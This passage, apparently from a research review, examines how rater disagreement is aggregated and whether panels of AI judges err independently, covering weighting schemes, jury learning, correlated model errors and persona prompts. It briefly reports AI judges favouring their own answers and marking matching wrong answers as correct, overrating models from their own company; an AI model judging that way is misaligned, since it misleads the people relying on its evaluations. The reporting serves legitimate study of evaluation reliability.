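In this second collection, the researchers knew the raters' backgrounds. White raters' agreement with the majority label averaged 0.42, and Black raters' averaged 0.37 (p = 0.03). This gap is about a fifth of the standard deviation within either group, so many Black raters matched the majority better than many white raters did. The test may also have counted some people more than once, because its degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 observations from 1,481 raters. If so, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

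Men and women did not differ significantly in how well they matched the majority label. Political groups did not differ significantly either, although moderates (0.42) scored slightly higher than conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38). Men and women may still have rated items differently, because two groups of equal size that disagree on many items will match the majority equally often if each group's view prevails on half of them. Comparing groups with the majority label mainly reveals those that are regularly outvoted, which is most likely to happen to small groups. Fleisig and colleagues attribute the racial gap to the small number of Black raters in typical pools.

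Experts can also disagree with a large and varied crowd. Trust and safety specialists labelled the 350 DICES conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34%. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. These experts write rating guidelines for a living, so they may have applied stricter rules. The crowd's labels would miss many violations if used to enforce those rules, but the experts' labels overstate how much users find unsafe.

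Software may reproduce whichever views dominate its training labels. Sap and colleagues compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who held fewer (0.17), but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The comparison cannot show whether majority voting caused the difference.

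### Other ways to combine the ratings

The simplest remedy is to publish more than the majority label. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail: the majority label alone, the share of raters who chose each label, each rater's labels without names, and those labels with information about each rater. The shares would show that 28% of raters called the remark harmful, but only the fourth level would show that most of those raters came from one group. The fourth level also poses the greatest privacy risk, because a detailed profile may identify a person, as the near-unique profiles in Fleisig and colleagues' data suggest.

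Raters may disagree because a remark is ambiguous or because it is clear but open to several valid views, a distinction Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) draw in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* If raters disagree about a slur because they don't know whether its author belongs to the group it refers to, telling them who wrote it may resolve the disagreement. If they disagree about whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech, more context won't help, and the disagreement itself is the result to report.

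A platform that must either remove a remark or leave it up has to turn the distribution of ratings into a decision. One way is to weight the groups of raters to match their shares of a stated population.

| Weight given to the minority group | Share calling the remark harmful | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the pool | 28% | Not harmful |
| 20%, to match a population that is one-fifth minority | 34% | Not harmful |
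| 50%, so that both groups count equally | 51% | Harmful |
| 100%, so that only the group concerned counts | 80% | Harmful |

Giving a small group a heavy weight makes the result depend on very few people. With equal group weights, the average of 80% and 22% is 51%, but one minority rater who changed their mind would move it by 5 percentage points and reverse the label, while one of the other 90 raters would move it by about half a point. The weighted result is only as precise as one from 36 equally weighted raters. An organiser who plans to give a small group a heavy weight should recruit more of its members, as the DICES team did when it aimed for equal numbers from each combination of age and ethnic group.

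Predicting what each rater would say is another way to deal with small groups. Fleisig and colleagues' system predicts which group a remark targets and how members of that group would rate it. It predicted their combined rating with 22% less error than a model that ignored who the raters were. A platform could use such predictions to find remarks on which the targeted group probably disagrees with everyone else, and ask members of that group to check them.

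Predicting disagreement can also help an organiser decide which texts need a wider panel. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, found that knowing raters' demographics improved predictions of how much they would disagree about a text. They then replaced the real raters with imaginary raters with 28 combinations of gender and ethnicity. If the predicted disagreement hardly changes, the text itself is probably controversial, but if it changes a lot, the result depends on who rated it.

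Organisers who only want to know which items people will disagree on may do better to predict disagreement directly than to predict each person's labels. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, using arguments that four people had labelled with the values behind them. Predicting each person's labels and checking whether they differed gave F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36, worse than random guessing at 0.51. Direct prediction scored 0.65 to 0.80. The researchers had balanced the data for the direct method only, which may account for some of the gap.

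### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, combined prediction with an explicit choice of whose views count. Their system needs a set of past ratings and information about the people who gave them, and it works in four steps:

1. The operator decides how many seats on the jury go to people with particular characteristics, such as six seats for members of a minority and six for others.
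2. The system picks past raters at random to fill those seats and predicts how each of them would rate a new remark.
3. It averages the twelve predictions, then repeats the draw many times with different jurors.
4. It takes the median of these averages as the verdict and shows the operator how the juries' opinions varied.

Drawing juries repeatedly prevents one unusual jury from deciding the outcome. For a remark like the one above, an average of 51% of jurors would call it harmful if six of the twelve seats were minority seats, and 41% if four were. The verdict therefore depends on how the operator allocates the seats, and the operator has to make that choice openly. A majority vote also divides influence between groups, but the division depends on who happened to sign up as a rater.

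The jurors are real people, but the system predicts their votes, so a jury can misrepresent a group whose members' ratings are hard to predict. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Gordon and colleagues compared their system with models that used only group information or predicted a single combined label. This leaves unclear whether group information improves predictions once the system knows how an individual has rated other comments. Even if it doesn't, the jury seats would still determine whose predicted votes count.

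Fleisig and colleagues object that operators may not recognise which group a remark targets, and may pick a jury that confirms their own opinion. The researchers' system picks the group automatically. This removes one opportunity for bias, but it assumes that the opinions of the people a remark targets should carry special weight.

### Whose views should count?

Statistical results cannot settle whether that assumption is right. Fleisig and colleagues defend it by arguing that the targeted group would suffer most of the harm, and that its members probably know the most about harm of that kind. The first argument is a claim about fairness. Someone who thinks rules for public speech should reflect the whole public could accept every fact about the ratings and still reject it. The second is partly factual, since insiders may recognise a coded insult that others miss.

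People who want to protect minority opinions still have to set a limit. Khurana and colleagues ask how much an opinion should count when only one person holds it, and whether users benefit more from opinions close to their own or from unfamiliar ones. Organisers also have to choose how to group people, and race and gender are not the only options. Sap and colleagues found that raters' views on free speech affected their ratings of anti-Black posts more than their race did, so a panel balanced by race could still lean heavily towards one side on free speech. But balancing a panel by belief would mean reserving seats for people with racist beliefs, which few organisers would want. Choosing groups therefore means deciding which differences of opinion deserve representation, and the organiser should state and justify that decision.

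But some disagreement may come from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 15% of their raters, some for working suspiciously fast and others for giving every conversation the same label. Suppose 100 people all find a remark harmless, but 15 of them click at random. About seven or eight will label it harmful, and a published distribution of the ratings will show a minority opinion that nobody holds. Majority voting removes this false minority, which is a good reason to use it when raters are unreliable and the question is not very divisive.

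Cleaning the data can also suppress honest opinions. The Dawid-Skene method treats dissent as error, so it could give low weight to a group that sincerely disagrees with everyone else. Simple filters could likewise exclude a very tolerant person who honestly rates almost everything as safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from noise.

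An organiser can partly separate sincere dissent from random clicking by checking whether raters are consistent. Sincere dissenters should mostly repeat their answers when they see the same remark a week later, while people who click at random will not. Sincere dissenters should also tend to object to similar remarks. Random clicking can't create a lasting difference between two groups unless one group does it more often, so a gap that persists among attentive raters probably reflects real opinion. Sap and colleagues included three attention checks for this reason. Such tests work best before anyone combines the ratings, because a majority label no longer shows who disagreed or how consistently.

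## Do different AI models judge as independently as different people?

Organisers who can't collect enough human ratings often use AI judges, which read an instruction and an item, sometimes with a reference answer, and return a label, a score or a preference. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), ten models each diagnosed 300 patients, and every diagnosis needed four scores. That was too many for doctors to provide, so the researchers averaged the scores of three models from different companies (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1). On a sample of 300 scores, the AI panel agreed fairly well with expert panels but was consistently stricter. Averaging had not removed this bias, so the researchers used the experts' scores to correct for it.

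### From one AI judge to a panel

In 2024 the usual AI judge was GPT-4, which was slow and expensive and tended to favour its own answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using several smaller models from different companies instead, so that no company's bias would dominate. The panel was Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In one test, the judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and the researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure the judges' agreement with human annotators.

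| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average of the three small models | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best of the three small models | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of all three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

*Agreement with human annotators on three sets of questions.*

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. But the small models mostly beat GPT-4 individually too, so GPT-4's poor performance on this task accounted for much of the panel's advantage. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

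The panel beat its average member by 0.02 to 0.03. It barely beat its best member on two sets and did worse on the third. An organiser should compare the panel with its best member if there are enough checked answers to identify that model, and with its average member if there aren't.

### Nine judges and about two votes

In May 2026, Kohli tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On the main dataset, MNLI, each model read pairs of statements, such as "A woman is carrying an umbrella" and "It is raining", and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open.

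The models judged 1,000 items from MNLI, 1,000 from a similar dataset called SNLI, and 1,000 from AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each of these items, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The models also judged 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies from RewardBench, where the better reply in each pair had been chosen in advance.

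| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Nine models whose errors correlate at 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula for effective votes. The panel was no better than its best member on MNLI and worse on the other three tests.

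The last row of the table comes from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers had disagreed. Within each group, Kohli counted how often each model gave each label, depending on which label was correct. For example, a model might answer "left open" 60% of the time, "implied" 25% and "contradicted" 15% on difficult items whose correct label is "left open". For each item, the simulation uses these rates to draw a label separately for each of the nine models, then takes the majority vote. It repeats this 10,000 times per item. The simulated judges are as skilled as the real ones, but one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

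Sorting items by difficulty matters because hard items can make even unrelated judges fail together. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 7% of the 22-point gap between predicted and actual accuracy, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten groups instead of three. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models. Items that people find easy and models find hard would fall into the "easy" group, and the simulation would count the models' failures on them as unexplained correlation.

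All nine models were right on 290 of the MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected with independent errors.

Some of these errors are debatable. On 22 of the 51 items that every model got wrong, fewer than half of the human labellers had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the models' errors were even more correlated on RewardBench, where the answers do not depend on a vote.

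### Changing the company barely helped

In Kohli's data, a company's name was a poor guide to which models would make different mistakes, so a panel drawn from several companies can still share errors. The average error correlation was 0.39 between models from different families, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models and 0.44 for the two Meta models. Two same-company pairs are too few for a precise comparison, but the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. The lowest reported correlation was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

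Kohli also kept only the most accurate model from each family. This panel of seven was worth 1.93 effective votes, slightly fewer than the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. The best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

### Why better weighting barely helped

Kohli replaced the simple majority vote with either the Dawid-Skene method or votes weighted by each model's past accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights designed to offset correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

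No set of weights can correct an item on which all nine models give the same wrong label. The Dawid-Skene method can also overestimate the accuracy of evaluators who make the same errors, as it did with the two X-ray readers from the same hospital. Weighting by accuracy changes little when accuracies are similar. On MNLI the models ranged from 64% to 72%, so the best model's vote would count only about 11% more than the worst model's.

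Weighting the models differently could have made this panel more accurate, even though Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from it. Giving all the weight to the best model, for example, would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The panel therefore lost accuracy partly because its members shared errors and partly because weaker models outvoted a better one, as can happen to the best doctor on a medical panel. An organiser would need checked answers to know which model to follow.

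### Are people really more independent?

Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would provide 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the nine models. According to the formula, these estimates imply error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 for people, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the models. The difference in panel size matters little, since nine people would still provide 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes.

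The method also favours people because Kohli defined the correct label as the one that most people chose. If 70 of the 100 labellers share a misconception, their answer counts as correct and the 30 who avoided the misconception count as mistaken. The comparison can therefore include errors made by most models but not errors made by most people, which are the most damaging kind of shared human error.

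For each item, Kohli's simulation drew ten labels from the pool of a hundred, so it also did not follow real people from one item to the next. It can estimate how often two strangers from the pool would both be wrong about an item, but not how often two colleagues with the same training would.

Careless mistakes also raise the human figure, just as the ten judges in the earlier example gained effective votes when they became careless and less accurate. The human labels varied a great deal in Li, Yu and Li (2026), *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, whose figures imply that two people picked at random would choose the same label on only about 55% of MNLI items.

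People probably made more varied errors than the models on these datasets, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Greater independence also does not make people more accurate. RewardBench would allow a fairer comparison because its answers do not come from a majority of the people being tested, but Kohli gives no human figure for it.

### A larger and newer panel

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement in September 2026 with 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The panel was worth 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Although it had newer models and was more than three times as large as Kohli's panel of nine, it did not provide more independent judgement.

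They also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, which matters more when a question has no correct answer. They compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. The 32 models came about as close to the full human distribution as a random sample of 2.3 people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, a different panel of 32 models came only as close as 1.5 people would, so asking two people at random would have given a better picture of how opinion was divided.

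Effective votes are calculated from the average correlation between pairs of models, which doesn't measure how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026) measured this directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that every model failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems in a set called MATH-500, so no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved them. On 130 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA, at least one of 52 models was always right, so a perfect method of choosing would have scored 100%.

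### Shared errors across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

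Even unrelated judges can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of all mistakes and two others attract 15% each. Two unrelated judges who are both wrong will then choose the same option 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked randomly among the three. People would also agree on tempting mistakes, such as the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but the study did not compare the models with people on these questions.

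Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate. On the HELM questions, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company added 7 points, sharing a basic architecture added 8, and higher accuracy added 5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capability increased. If an organiser picks the strongest model from each company, the errors those models still make may therefore overlap heavily.

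Shared errors also distort the scores that AI judges give. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, the judging model marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, and understated that of stronger ones.

### Similar answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers to open-ended writing requests, which have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and measured the similarity of their answers with software that compares meanings. In the main analysis of 25 models, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

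Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar. They found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8, their threshold for close similarity. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded it two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains only part of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models, and 80% of them included a river.

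Jiang and colleagues did not ask people to write answers for comparison. But a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. This supports the idea that models are unusually alike, though two models that write similar metaphors may still judge people's metaphors differently.

### Where might the shared errors come from?

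Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping sources of training data, or train their models on text that other models wrote. Either would resemble the shared evidence that makes human experts agree. Companies keep most details of their training secret, so neither explanation has been tested properly. A simpler possible explanation for the finding that more accurate models share more errors is that better models make fewer careless mistakes, so more of their remaining errors are ones that their common sources encourage.

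Shared conventions are another possible cause. In Kohli's MNLI data, "contradicted" was the correct label for only 16.5% of items, but it was the models' wrong answer in 51% of the cases where all nine failed. The models seem to apply the label more broadly than most people do. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families on 198 science questions, and the panel was unanimously wrong on six. Liu excluded two of these and traced each of the other four to a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as a modelling assumption that led all the models to the same wrong number.

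Some apparent shared errors may come from flawed tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence. It lists flawed questions as a possible reason, alongside training biases and common misconceptions. If the official answer is wrong, judges who answer correctly will all be marked wrong. The study's evidence is weak because it had only 46 questions in common.

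Comparing judges with real outcomes avoids the problem of faulty answer keys. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users. Judges that used different models agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than they agreed with the real results. If they had only the truth in common, they would have agreed with one another less than with the truth, so they must have shared some other influence, perhaps similar assumptions about what users like.

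### When do mixed panels win?

Panels of different models sometimes beat their best member, but not often when they decide by simple majority vote. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models and had each trio vote on the answers to questions. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, but a few, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, were newer. A trio beat its strongest member in 10% of cases on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 5% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.6% on questions that required combining several documents.

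Every trio had some questions that its strongest member got wrong and another member got right. But the other two members both had to be right to correct the strongest one, and for each time they corrected it, they outvoted it about three to four times when it was right. When Kim used half of the questions to choose the strongest member and the other half to test the trio, the success rates rose to 16%, 13% and 3%, because the chosen model was not always the best on the new questions.

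In two studies, panels of AI judges showed little or no clear improvement over the best single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten panels of three small models scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no panel that clearly beat its best member on any of seven test sets.

Panels did much better at finding mistakes in long mathematical arguments. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), several models each listed the faulty steps in 200 solutions to competition problems, then discussed their lists in a session led by a moderator model. The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of faulty steps that a judge caught with the share of sound steps that it passed.

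| Jury | Best member alone | Jury after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Five small and medium-sized open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| The same four with GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| Three copies of one open model, gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |

*Open models are those that anyone can download.*

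The three copies of gpt-oss-120b gained about as much as the mixed juries, so most of the improvement came from pooling the jurors' findings, not from using different models. One reading of a long argument misses many faults, and a second reading catches some of them, even if the same model does both. A simple majority vote on each step scored 9 to 26 points lower than discussion, because jurors often found different faults and few faults appeared on most of the lists. Simply combining all the lists captured most of the benefit.

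This task is more like the searches in Hong and Page's theorem than like averaging estimates. Once one juror points out a false step, the others can check it, so one juror's discovery can change the verdict. GPT-5.4 found most of the faults alone, which left the other jurors little to add.

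## Can roles and prompts make AI judges differ as people do?

An easy way to get several AI judges is to give one model several prompts. These can try to reproduce human differences in skill ("You are a leading radiologist"), thinking style ("Think step by step") and background ("You are a 60-year-old Black woman"). Such prompts often change a model's answers, but they help a panel on a factual question only if they make the answers more accurate or the errors less alike. The evidence on both is mostly discouraging.

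### Telling a model that it is an expert

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested twelve personas on six models. Eight of the personas were experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and writing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. When asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, one model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona but miscounted the outcomes with a mathematician's persona.

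Expert personas raised scores on tasks where style and format matter, such as writing, role play and extracting information from a text. But an AI judge gave those scores, and Hu and colleagues point out that the science persona added no facts and only steered the model towards the structured format the judge preferred. They suggest that a persona makes a model prioritise following instructions over recalling facts, which is plausible but untested.

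Some of the models were small, and they were answering questions rather than judging answers. Roles seem to affect judges less. In *SLMJury*, the best small models marked solutions against a reference answer while playing six characters, such as a strict marker and a lenient one. Their accuracy varied by at most 0.55% from one character to another.

A professional role can also fail to improve a model's accuracy even when it suits the task. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) asked three models which of two stories was more like a third, with each model answering as 31 different characters. The literary critic was right 66.6% of the time, and a professional football player, whose prompt included the words "not sure why you got this task", was right 67.0% of the time. The feminist literary critic came last with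 63.6%, though the researchers note that this character's readings may be valid but missing from the answer key.

Telling a model to act as a literary critic doesn't add to what it has read. A marking scheme or a set of checked examples might help more, because it can contain something the model didn't already know.

### Quick answers and step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model for either an immediate verdict or its reasoning first is the nearest counterpart to Keck and Tang's intuitive and analytical instructions. *SLMJury* compared the two methods for 13 small models, allowing about ten words for an immediate verdict and several thousand for reasoning. Immediate verdicts were more accurate for eight of the models on mathematics, while reasoning first was more accurate for eight on general questions. The largest difference was on a test of working out who or what a pronoun refers to, where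 reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 95%. Reasoning may help less on mathematics because checking a solution often only requires comparing its final number with the reference.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), more reasoning effort did not make judges more accurate or more lenient. The 60 designs tested averaged 96.5% accuracy, so there was little room for improvement.

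How roles and prompts affect shared errors also matters for a panel. Kohli reran the nine judges on the same 1,000 MNLI items, changing one thing at a time.

| Change made to all nine judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 0.394 | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels listed in reverse order | 0.399 | 2.15 | 72.9% |
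| Higher temperature (more random choice of words) | 0.393 | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.456 | 1.94 | 69.2% |

Only reasoning made much difference, and it made the panel worse. Accuracy fell and the models' errors became more correlated, so carelessness can't explain the extra errors. Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Reasoning may also have led the models to read the statements more strictly than ordinary people do, which could be marked wrong because the "correct" label was the one most people had chosen.

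These results leave open whether mixing the two modes would help, because every change applied to all nine judges at once. They compare reasoning judges with each other and direct judges with each other, but not reasoning judges with direct ones. In Keck and Tang's football experiment, errors were only about half as correlated between modes as within them, so measuring only the correlations within modes would have missed the benefit of mixing.

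Kohli's existing data could help to settle this. The same models judged the same items both directly and with reasoning, so a researcher could compare the errors one model made when judging directly with those another made when reasoning, without rerunning any model.

### Panels that mix prompts

It is hard to find published tests of a panel in which half the AI judges answer directly and half reason first. The closest experiments mix other kinds of prompts.

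In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, AI judges predicted which version of a web page would win an A/B test. One model cast 16 votes per test with its usual prompt and 16 more with a prompt rewritten to correct its habit of picking the original page too often. The two sets of verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with each other, but only about 0.2 with the real results. In all 36 cases where both sets were unanimous, they gave the same verdict. Panels with eight votes from each prompt showed no statistically significant improvement over panels with a single prompt.

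Changing the model instead of the prompt lowered the agreement to 0.74. Fifteen professional A/B testers agreed with one another at 0.53 on a separate set of 50 tests. They were therefore more varied than either pair of AI panels, but their predictions were no better than chance. The company behind the study sells such predictions and describes these findings as exploratory.

Upravitelev and colleagues used a design closer to Keck and Tang's. Eighteen of their characters were "practitioners", most with an explicit way of analysing a text, and the other 13 were lay people such as a taxi driver and a nurse. The practitioners' errors were less correlated with one another (0.39) than the lay characters' were (0.46). The practitioners' combined vote was right on 76.0% of the stories, and the lay characters' on 75.3%.

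When all 31 voted together, they were right on 75.8% of the stories. Keck and Tang's mixed crowds had clearly beaten both of the groups they came from, but this mixed crowd scored between its two groups. The three results differ by no more than two stories out of only 200, so there is no sign that mixing the two kinds of character helped.

Voting among the characters beat the average character, raising accuracy from 69% to 74% on one of the models. But a vote among 31 answers to one plain prompt might have done the same, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the characters contributed anything. Picking the best characters didn't help. A set of eight that scored 82% in cross-validation on the original items scored 70.5% on 400 new ones, almost exactly what the full set scored.

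*Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) reports more encouraging results from having a model write several interpretations of a yes-or-no question, answer each one, and put the answers to a vote. This consistently improved accuracy, often by more than a panel of different models did. The method changes the question without changing the judge's character. For example, a botanist and a cook would answer "Is a tomato a fruit?" differently, and considering both readings may reveal an ambiguity the model would otherwise have missed.

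### Answering as a member of a group

On evaluative questions, organisers use persona prompts to make a model rate items as people of a given background would. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* found that raters' recorded characteristics explained at most about a tenth of the variation in ratings in the datasets it examined, so there is often little for such a prompt to reproduce. The study also gave six models descriptions of real raters and asked the models to predict those raters' answers.

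On Sap and colleagues' offensiveness ratings, the descriptions reduced the models' average error by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Nearly all of that came from Llama-2-70b, whose error fell from 1.70 to 0.91. The other five models improved by about 0.01 on average, and GPT-4 became slightly worse. According to the study, Beck and colleagues (2024) also found that such prompts help some models and not others. Persona prompts worked better on survey questions where background matters more. On those questions, a large model captured up to 81% of the variation explained by a statistical model fitted to the real answers.

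A prompt can get a group's average right and still misrepresent the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites a warning by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that language models may misportray groups and erase the variety within them. The researchers therefore compared whole distributions of ratings. They had 23 publicly downloadable models rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with and without a persona.

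The score measures how much of the model's probability has to move, and how far, to match the group's actual ratings. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose everyone in a group chooses 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the model gives 3 and 4 a 50% chance each. Half of the probability has to move one step out of a possible four, so the score is 1 − 0.5 / 4 = 0.875.

Without a persona, the models matched white and college-educated raters best. Adding a persona improved five of the 12 models that companies had trained to follow instructions, made no difference to two and worsened the other five. The effects on particular groups were larger than the average effect. When these models rated offensiveness as a Black person, their score against real Black raters fell by 0.074.

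| Group named in the prompt | How the group's ratings differed from the average | How the prompt changed the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

*Offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, for models trained to follow instructions.*

If the prompts worked as intended, the two columns would match. The women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling a model to answer as a woman made it noticeably stricter. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype of who takes offence. The models' ratings were generally too high already, so a prompt that raised them further made them match people's ratings less well, even when the change was in the right direction.

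Giving a model a persona can understate how much the people in a group disagree. Four women rated a comment in the data that complained about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A Llama model told to answer as a woman gave a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all".

The evidence of exaggeration is weaker than the evidence of a poor match. The offensiveness ratings come from Pei and Jurgens, and the difference of 0.052 for Black raters equals about 0.2 points on the original five-point scale. That is roughly the gap that stopped being statistically significant when Maurer and colleagues allowed for differences between individual raters. The true gap could be zero or as large as the model's 0.080. But the study does show that the prompts failed to bring the models closer to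 the Black raters who took part.

Persona prompts did improve the match for 10 of 11 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The average gain was only 0.014, but it appeared for almost every group. However, the base models had also rated offensiveness too high without personas, and most personas lowered those ratings. Some of the improvement was therefore a general correction unrelated to the group in the prompt.

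Personas are more reliable at producing variety. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that personas made seven models' opinions much more varied. Most of the increase came from the simplest descriptions, and using a wide range of personas mattered more than describing each one in detail. But an organiser who wants to represent the public needs opinions in the proportions that people hold them, which greater variety doesn't guarantee.

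### Roles in a discussion

*ChatEval* (2023), an early study in which copies of one model discussed an answer before scoring it, found that giving the copies different roles was essential. The roles included a member of the public, a critic and a scientist. When the researchers gave two copies of ChatGPT the same role of "Annotator", discussion brought no real improvement over a single judge. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the gain from ChatEval's varied roles at roughly 10–16% in correlation with human judgements.

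Later results are less favourable to discussion. In *SLMJury*, three small models criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell in every arrangement. The arrangements differed in models or temperature rather than roles, so they did not test ChatEval's claim directly. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which examined ChatEval's roles along with other methods, argues for mixing different models instead.

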